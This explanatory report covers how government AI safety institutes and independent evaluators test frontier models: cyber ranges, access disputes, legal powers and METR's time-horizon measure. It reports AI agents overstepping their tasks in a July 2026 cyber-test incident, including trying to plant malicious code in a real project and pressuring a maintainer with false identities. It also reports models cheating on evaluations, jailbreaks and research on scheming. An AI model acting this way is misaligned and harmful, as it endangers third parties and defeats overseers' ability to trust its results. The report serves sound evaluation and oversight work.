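The original consortium had nine areas of work, including secure development, red-teaming, authenticating digital content, and workforce skills. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six groups in the new one: testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, evaluation science, the bias and limitations of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. Content authentication and workforce skills no longer have their own groups. The new consortium still covers bias, which the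 British government had excluded from its own institute's work the year before. The practical effect of these changes is hard to judge because NIST had published no record of what the earlier consortium discussed or achieved.

A change in who directs the American centre could matter more than either of its new names. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

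According to NIST, the centre has issued at least one document under its latest name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The halt may therefore apply mainly to its assessments of particular models, which members of Congress began asking about in August. Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Either way, CAISSI would still be a technical government body without regulatory powers, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its results if political staff decided which ones to release.

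## How an institute tests a frontier model

An institute first needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. UK AISI has voluntary agreements with the major companies, and in October 2026 Britain's AI minister confirmed that the institute's staff were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the simulated company network, shows how an evaluation then proceeds.

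### Getting access to the model

AISI said in 2024 that it focuses on models likely to match or beat the best available. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 models. OpenAI gave AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which staff tested from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, which left little time for retraining. It could more easily have responded to the findings by changing the filters or restricting who could use the model.

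The developer or the institute usually switches off some of the model's safeguards to test for dangerous abilities, because a refusal would hide what the model can do for someone with a working jailbreak.

Other staff test the safeguards. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a red team using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. The team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. An institute needs to test both capabilities and safeguards, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to release than a weaker one with poor safeguards.

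Developers can attach conditions to this access. Since August 2026, Anthropic has required outside testers to run models with reduced cyber safeguards on isolated computers, with no internet access by default. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that testers must also check that the computers are secure beforehand and monitor the models throughout.

### From a threat to a task

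Testers cannot let a model attack a real company to find out whether it would succeed. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual alternative, in which evaluators work out how an AI system could cause harm, then design safer proxy tasks that require similar abilities. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise connects the design of a test to a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. For example, if the threat is a criminal with no technical training, testing whether the model can carry out a long attack by itself is a better proxy than a quiz about computer security.

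UK AISI first adapted public "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness in a computer to reach hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete many connected steps.

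One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers planted weaknesses that form a chain of 32 steps, so staff can record how far a model gets even if it does not finish.

Zero Energy has no planted attack route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it. It has separate areas for ordinary business, system management and research. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy's protections include a dedicated computer for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a model must produce the correct stored credential for an administrator's account in the research area to succeed.

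Specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI. The institute therefore started testing without a known solution. Failure by every model would have been harder to interpret than a success, because staff could not have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible.

### Comparing models with people

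Evaluators also want a human baseline, a measurement or estimate of how well people do the same task. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved a difficult puzzle in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Digital Today, while the institute estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours. This gives some idea of the model's speed, but one puzzle is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a whole attack, and an estimate is a weaker baseline than timing several experts.

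The NCSC's review is only a rough human comparison for Zero Energy because the specialists were checking a design. They might have found a route if they had spent several days trying to break into the finished network.

### Repeated runs, budgets and scores

A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators repeat each test. The institute's main results on the two ranges in 2026 were as follows.

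| Range | Result reported | Model | Runs that reached the final objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

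An unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both ranges then in the institute's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The improvement from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence of a high success rate. A model with a 75 per cent chance of success on each run would complete all 12 only about 3 per cent of the time.

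Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the words and parts of words a model processes). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have made the older model look far less capable than it was. The institute has found that raising the computing limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve.

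Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer, as on Zero Energy. But a correct answer does not show how the model got it. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For instance, a model might find the answer in a file the designers forgot to delete, and get full marks without the skill they meant to test. Evaluators therefore also have to examine transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did.

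### What the Zero Energy result supports

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a completed task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but it is unclear how well that ability carries over to other settings. The two Astra models can take control of at least one hardened, simulated network without human help.

The simulation was easier to attack than a well-defended company's network because it had no human defenders, its software lacked recent security updates, and staff had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well there. The configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords, so the test could not show whether they would have got in from outside. In the next version, the institute plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside it.

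Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He also expected models with published weights to reach a similar level during 2027. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would require an uplift study.

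The comparison between models is more reliable than any prediction about real companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and the two models that solved the range came out only a few months apart. The institute had expected that no public model would finish Zero Energy in 2026. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Reporting the results

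When staff find a weakness in a model's safeguards, they tell the developer, which tries to fix it and reports back. They also inform other parts of government. The prime minister received the Zero Energy findings before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The public usually learns the results later. The institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after that model's release. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections against risky cyber requests. This is a fair point about the immediate danger to the public, but the capability finding still matters if someone steals the weights or defeats those protections.

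### Inspect

UK AISI published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024. Anyone can use or change it for free. An evaluator builds a test from a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. For a chemistry quiz, the solver might send each question to the model and collect the answer. For an agent, it can let the model use software tools over many steps. The scorer can compare the result with a stored answer or have another model grade it. Inspect also saves a log of the run, which evaluators can check for cheating or faults in the test.

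Inspect can use a sandbox to run programs that an agent writes, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes. The institute has also released dozens of ready-made tests and Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts. Another of its tools, optstop, repeats a test until the result is precise or stable enough.

Other organisations also use Inspect. METR, the independent evaluator in Berkeley, moved its main tests of AI agents to it, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs benchmarks with it. Shared software makes it easier for one organisation to repeat another's test, but a fault in the software could affect every organisation that uses it.

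### An experiment on persuasion

To find out whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, researchers from UK AISI and several universities ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these answers with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. They used 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. *Science* published the study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in December 2025.

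The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information the models received about each participant. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual generally mattered less. The most effective approaches produced conversations full of factual claims, but methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

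These percentages describe changes in the size of the effect, not the share of people who changed their minds. If an ordinary model moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 per cent increase would raise this to about 15 points. The participants had agreed to take part and read the model's messages, whereas many voters would ignore a political chatbot, so the experiments are better evidence of what makes AI persuasive than of how much it will influence an election.

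### The American evaluations

The US centre, now CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Some were of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the centre test models before and after release, including in classified settings with specialists from other agencies.

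The public can examine only part of this work. In late 2024, the centre and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both institutes announced the results. In June 2026, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still appeared on UK AISI's website in July, and found that the model was behind the leading private American models in cyber capability.

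The centre also develops tests with companies. In October 2026, Scale AI, which sells AI data and testing services, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. Specialists wrote questions whose answers could help with legitimate or harmful work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried them on about 30 models, which were typically about 50 per cent accurate, and that the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The test shows which models answer accurately and where their safeguards are weak, but a correct answer does not mean that a novice could carry out the chemistry.

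### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the models access to the internet. On 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They found that an agent had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

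AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions outside the agents' task in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept its code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no lasting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

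Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The institute also could not tell whether or when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

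The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were stunts to show off developers' new tools. That is less plausible for UK AISI's report, since the institute sells no models and describes its own mistakes in the report.

None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. The institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the intended solution seem impossible. But the mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when their instructions were correct.

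Nancy Leveson's approach to accidents fits this case well because the main failure was one of control. Staff had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved. Their monitoring was designed to protect the institute's systems in general, not to watch what agents did during a test. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed.

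UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume after three changes, made with support from the NCSC:

- **Internet access.** Staff have to justify giving agents access, and network controls restrict what the agents can reach.
- **Monitoring.** A system watches each run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the task.
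- **Test design.** Designers assume that an agent may go beyond its task and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

These changes can make a test less realistic. A criminal's agent could search the internet for tools and information, so a model tested offline may seem less capable than it would be in use. Evaluators could reduce this problem by copying useful tools into the sandbox, but they would have to guess which ones the model might need. The institute can also study dangerous behaviour in simulation. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

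Other testers had made a different mistake. Anthropic investigated four incidents in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A rule against deliberately granting access would not have prevented this, so testers also have to check that the isolation works before each run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that they should also record every test's configuration, so that they can identify the affected runs if somebody finds an error months later.

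UK AISI ran Zero Energy in November without internet access and monitored the models' actions separately. Its review still missed the router error that gave the models access to internal systems, but the error affected only the simulated network and how the result should be interpreted.

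## Whether an institute without legal powers can check a developer

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 because OpenAI had agreed to it, and OpenAI did not need the institute's approval to release the model soon afterwards. An outside body acts as a check on a developer only if its work can change what the developer does when the developer would rather carry on. For that, four conditions have to hold:

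1. The body sees the model early enough for a finding to matter.
2. It has the skill and money to find problems.
3. It can report what it finds, even if the report embarrasses a company or a government.
4. Something follows from the report, such as a repair, a delay or a penalty.

To check a developer, an institute needs early access to models, competent testers, freedom to publish and findings that have consequences. Doing well on three of these does not make up for failing the fourth. An excellent test comes too late if the model went on sale last month, and an early, expert warning achieves little if everyone can ignore it. A law can provide access and consequences fairly directly, but it cannot make testers competent. It protects their freedom to publish only if it also makes them independent of ministers.

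### Seeing the model in time

UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill and, as became clear in the autumn of 2026, on the American government. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* cites a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

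The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a serious reason, because a model that is good at finding security holes gives whoever has it first a head start. But the request also meant that British testers could begin only when American officials had finished.

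On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Access was already patchy before the request became public, though it never disappeared completely. Earlier in September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but lacked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations.

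UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra only shortly before its release. If the test had started 17 days later, customers would already have been using the model.

Asked how long the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

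The American centre also works through voluntary agreements, but companies have stronger reasons to cooperate with its government. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A company that has been through this will hesitate to refuse a White House request, even if no law requires it to comply. The lack of a testing law therefore matters less in the United States than in Britain, although the influence belongs to the White House, not the centre's staff.

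Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it has the legal power to demand access to models for evaluation. But the Act does not make companies wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. A company can also launch in the United States first and bring the model to Europe later.

A body that first sees a model a few days before its launch cannot prevent harms that occur during development. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, when no customer was involved. A British parliamentary committee on business and science wants safeguards to apply during the development of AI systems as well as after deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

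### Skill and money

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That puts the British figure at roughly $80 million. The American centre's whole budget would pay for 25 people at the $400,000 salary that Ahmed mentioned for alignment work at Anthropic. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, although it also pays less than private companies.

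Money matters mainly because staff are expensive. At the median price, twelve runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in computing, but staff spent five months building the network. A small team can run other people's tests on many models, but it will struggle to design new tests as quickly as models master the old ones. The American centre's budget understates what it can do, however, because it can borrow specialists from other agencies.

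The centre's leadership has been less stable than its funding. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since been acting director. The director has to negotiate access with companies and defend unwelcome findings inside the government, which are both hard to do part-time. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests does not seem to want it weak.

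UK AISI's July incident showed that a large budget does not guarantee good testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. Under the AI Act, the Commission can instead appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it still needs enough expertise of its own to choose them and understand their results.

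### Freedom to report

The White House was involved in running the American centre even before June 2026, when its officials stopped the centre from publishing assessments of models. CNA, citing The Information, reports that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre. The three senior officials due to move from the centre to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

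Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this kind of work. Critics' fear that officials will suppress findings is reasonable. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026), so a report that a leading American model is unsafe would be inconvenient for him.

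A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Supporters' hope that the centre will gain influence is also plausible. Cairncross's office could persuade two of the largest developers to hold models back from Britain, so it can probably persuade them to give models to an American tester.

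Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different conditions. A centre that answers to the White House may see models sooner and have more influence over what happens next, while outsiders learn less about what it found. Secret findings can help the government protect its own networks, but they are of little use to a hospital deciding whether to buy a model, or to a researcher who suspects the test was flawed. If the centre starts publishing again, and some of its results are unfavourable to American companies, the critics' case will look much weaker.

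UK AISI is also part of a government. On 29 November it warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that human oversight might not keep pace with AI. Developers, it added, already had AI systems working on the successors to their current models, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The institute also said it was highly uncertain whether AI systems could eventually develop more capable versions of themselves without people. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter.

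The letter supported what Burnham wanted to say, so its publication is weak evidence that the institute could publish something he disliked. The institute's report on the July incident is better evidence because it describes the institute's own mistakes.

The institute might also go easy on a company to keep its access. There is some evidence against this, since OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the institute published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on suppliers. But one case does not settle the question, and outsiders cannot see findings that an institute decides not to publish.

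Legal powers would not remove this problem. The Commission has to protect trade secrets it learns while enforcing the AI Act, which limits what it can reveal. It also negotiates trade with the American government, so it has political reasons to be careful with American companies.

### What happens after a report

UK AISI's findings have led developers to repair many weaknesses before release, though no law required them to. Developers were happy to make these repairs, but an institute without legal powers would find it harder to persuade one to delay a release by several months while a competitor launches.

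The institute's recent influence has been clearer on politicians. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four proposed guardrails is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who credits the change in Burnham's attitude to both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits.

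Developers received requests as a result. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In October, Narayan had told them not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. UK AISI itself has not asked for more. In its October 2026 paper on technical best practice, it said it did not wish to mandate requirements, and a developer that ignores the paper breaks no rule.

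The AI Act gives the Commission much stronger tools.

| Subject | European Commission | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Can demand them from the developer | Can ask for them |
| Access to a model | Can demand it for an evaluation, including access to source code | Negotiates it with each developer |
| A serious risk | Can require the developer to reduce it | Tells the developer, and may publish |
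| Sale of the model | Can restrict it, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market | No power |
| Refusal to cooperate | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty |

A company with annual sales of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can evaluate a model only if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the Act, or if the Commission needs to investigate an EU-wide risk. These steps take time, and frontier models change quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months, so a six-month investigation could end with a ruling on a model that few people still used.

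The powers were also only four months old in December 2026. Companies may already be more careful because the powers exist, but this is hard to observe.

### The case for voluntary testing

A voluntary institute can start quickly. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023 and was testing models the following year, while the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. Britain could also change its tests from one month to the next, since no law specified them. The EU has gained some of this flexibility by putting much of the technical detail in its code of practice, which is easier to revise than the Act.

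Supporters of voluntary testing also value trust. De Zoete credited "trusted relationships" for the range of models the institute can test. A company that could be fined for what it showed testers might let its lawyers decide what to show. The worry is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly testimony from people who benefit from the present arrangement. Nobody has compared what a developer tells a voluntary tester with what it tells a regulator.

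Customers are also worse off if companies keep their products out of a regulated country. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain, and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation. But Britain had no general AI law, so a good part of even the EU figure probably has causes other than AI law, such as privacy rules or a company's decision to serve its home market first.

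Finally, a regulator that can block a model needs a rule for deciding when to do so. Evaluations cannot yet measure how likely a model is to do serious harm in the world. The parliamentary committee listed the lack of agreed definitions of unacceptable harm first among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. A regulator has to turn an uncertain finding into a decision to allow or block the model and then defend that decision in court, whereas UK AISI can publish the finding and explain the uncertainty.

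### The case for legal powers

The events of September 2026 are the best argument for a law. UK AISI lost access because another government intervened, even though it had done nothing to lose the developers' trust. Voluntary access can also be selective. De Zoete said the models his institute tests "represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is a sensible way to choose a sample, but if the company decides which models are in it, it may leave out those that most need testing.

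If an institute cannot penalise a developer, the developer still decides whether its own product is safe. Companies told the parliamentary committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that each company set its own safety threshold and decided whether its models met it. Former employees described commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet. Even a company that wants to be safe may lower its threshold when a rival is about to launch.

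A British law could not have solved the whole problem, however. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it cannot make the American government allow a test. Smith stresses that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and depends on foreign models. If ministers banned a leading model, British companies and security teams would lose it while attackers elsewhere kept it. The EU has a similar weakness, but staying out of its larger market would cost a company more.

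Under the parliamentary committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment or suspend a service. UK AISI would remain a scientific body, but its conversations with developers would change because developers would know that its evidence could reach the regulator.

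American aviation also separates investigation from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can legally compel people to hand over evidence, but it cannot ground an aircraft or order a repair. It publishes recommendations, and the transportation department must answer them in writing within 90 days. A government could similarly give an institute some legal powers without making it a regulator, such as the right to see models and to receive a public answer to its findings. This would address selective access and companies ignoring findings, while leaving fines and bans to another body.

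### What British ministers have proposed

Ministers moved towards legislation in autumn 2026, but not towards giving UK AISI a right of access. In September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI agents that escape human oversight.

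The UK government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith reads the clause much more broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and the government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions.

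In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the radio station LBC, Miller describes a narrower clause. He writes that it would let the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller works for HelmGuard, a security company that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

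Even on Smith's reading, the powers would reach a developer through the essential services that use its model, and would not give UK AISI a general right to test frontier models before release. The secondary legislation could make the clause stronger or weaker than either writer expects. The parliamentary committee wants a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Burnham's statement on 30 November did not include a statutory power for the institute, and ministers had announced none by early December. UK AISI will therefore have to negotiate access to the next model, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

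## Independent evaluators outside government

Independent evaluators, which belong to neither the government nor the developer, also have to negotiate access to models, and they have no government backing if a developer refuses. They fill three roles, though one organisation may take on all of them.

| Role | Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring capabilities | What can the model do? | The model, preferably with its safeguards off |
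| Investigating incidents | What happened, and why? | Logs, transcripts and the staff who were involved |
| Auditing practices | Are the company's safety claims true and well supported? | Internal documents and systems, and a standard to judge them by |

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, has done all three. METR (2026) is an example of the third. It reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim may still have been true.

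Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed rules, but AI evaluators have few such rules to work from. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, acknowledged that technical standards for testing frontier models were lacking and that few outside organisations could do rigorous assessments.

### METR, Apollo Research and Irregular

Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI, founded ARC Evals in 2022 within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit set up by Paul Christiano. The group announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and renamed itself METR that December, according to METR's *Updates*. METR stressed in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early tests for companies were informal pilots and that it had no formal arrangement with any developer.

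METR has since grown considerably. In August 2026 it reported funding commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models.

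Apollo Research, founded in 2023, has a narrower focus, which its *18-month update* (2024) describes as "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning a model that appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Its staff look for models that hide their abilities, deceive their users or sabotage work. Apollo started on charitable grants and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. According to its *Scheming research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed people in tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. On the same day in February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

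Irregular is a security company that builds simulated cyberattacks and sells its services to AI developers. It was called Pattern Labs until 2025, when it announced $80 million from investors. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it used METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as an extra check on important risks. Because AI developers are its customers, Irregular has a financial reason to avoid offending them. Losing a developer's goodwill would not threaten METR's finances, but it would leave METR with much less to study.

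### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR collects software tasks and establishes how long each takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.
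2. The model attempts the tasks repeatedly, which gives a success rate for each.
3. METR fits a curve to these results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is *p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

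Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If success rate follows a logistic curve in the natural log of task length, these two points imply a slope *k* of about 0.58, so the model should complete roughly 70 per cent of one-hour tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore more relevant to a company that needs reliable work.

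A horizon of five hours refers to how long a task takes a person. The model may finish the same task in minutes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well a model would negotiate a contract.

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much judgement goes into measuring a model's time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

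| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeding honestly in two, failing honestly in three and cheating in five. Evaluators can correctly calculate three success rates, each measuring something different. The rate is 20 per cent if they count cheating as failure, 70 per cent if they count it as success, and 40 per cent (two out of five) if they discard the cheating attempts.

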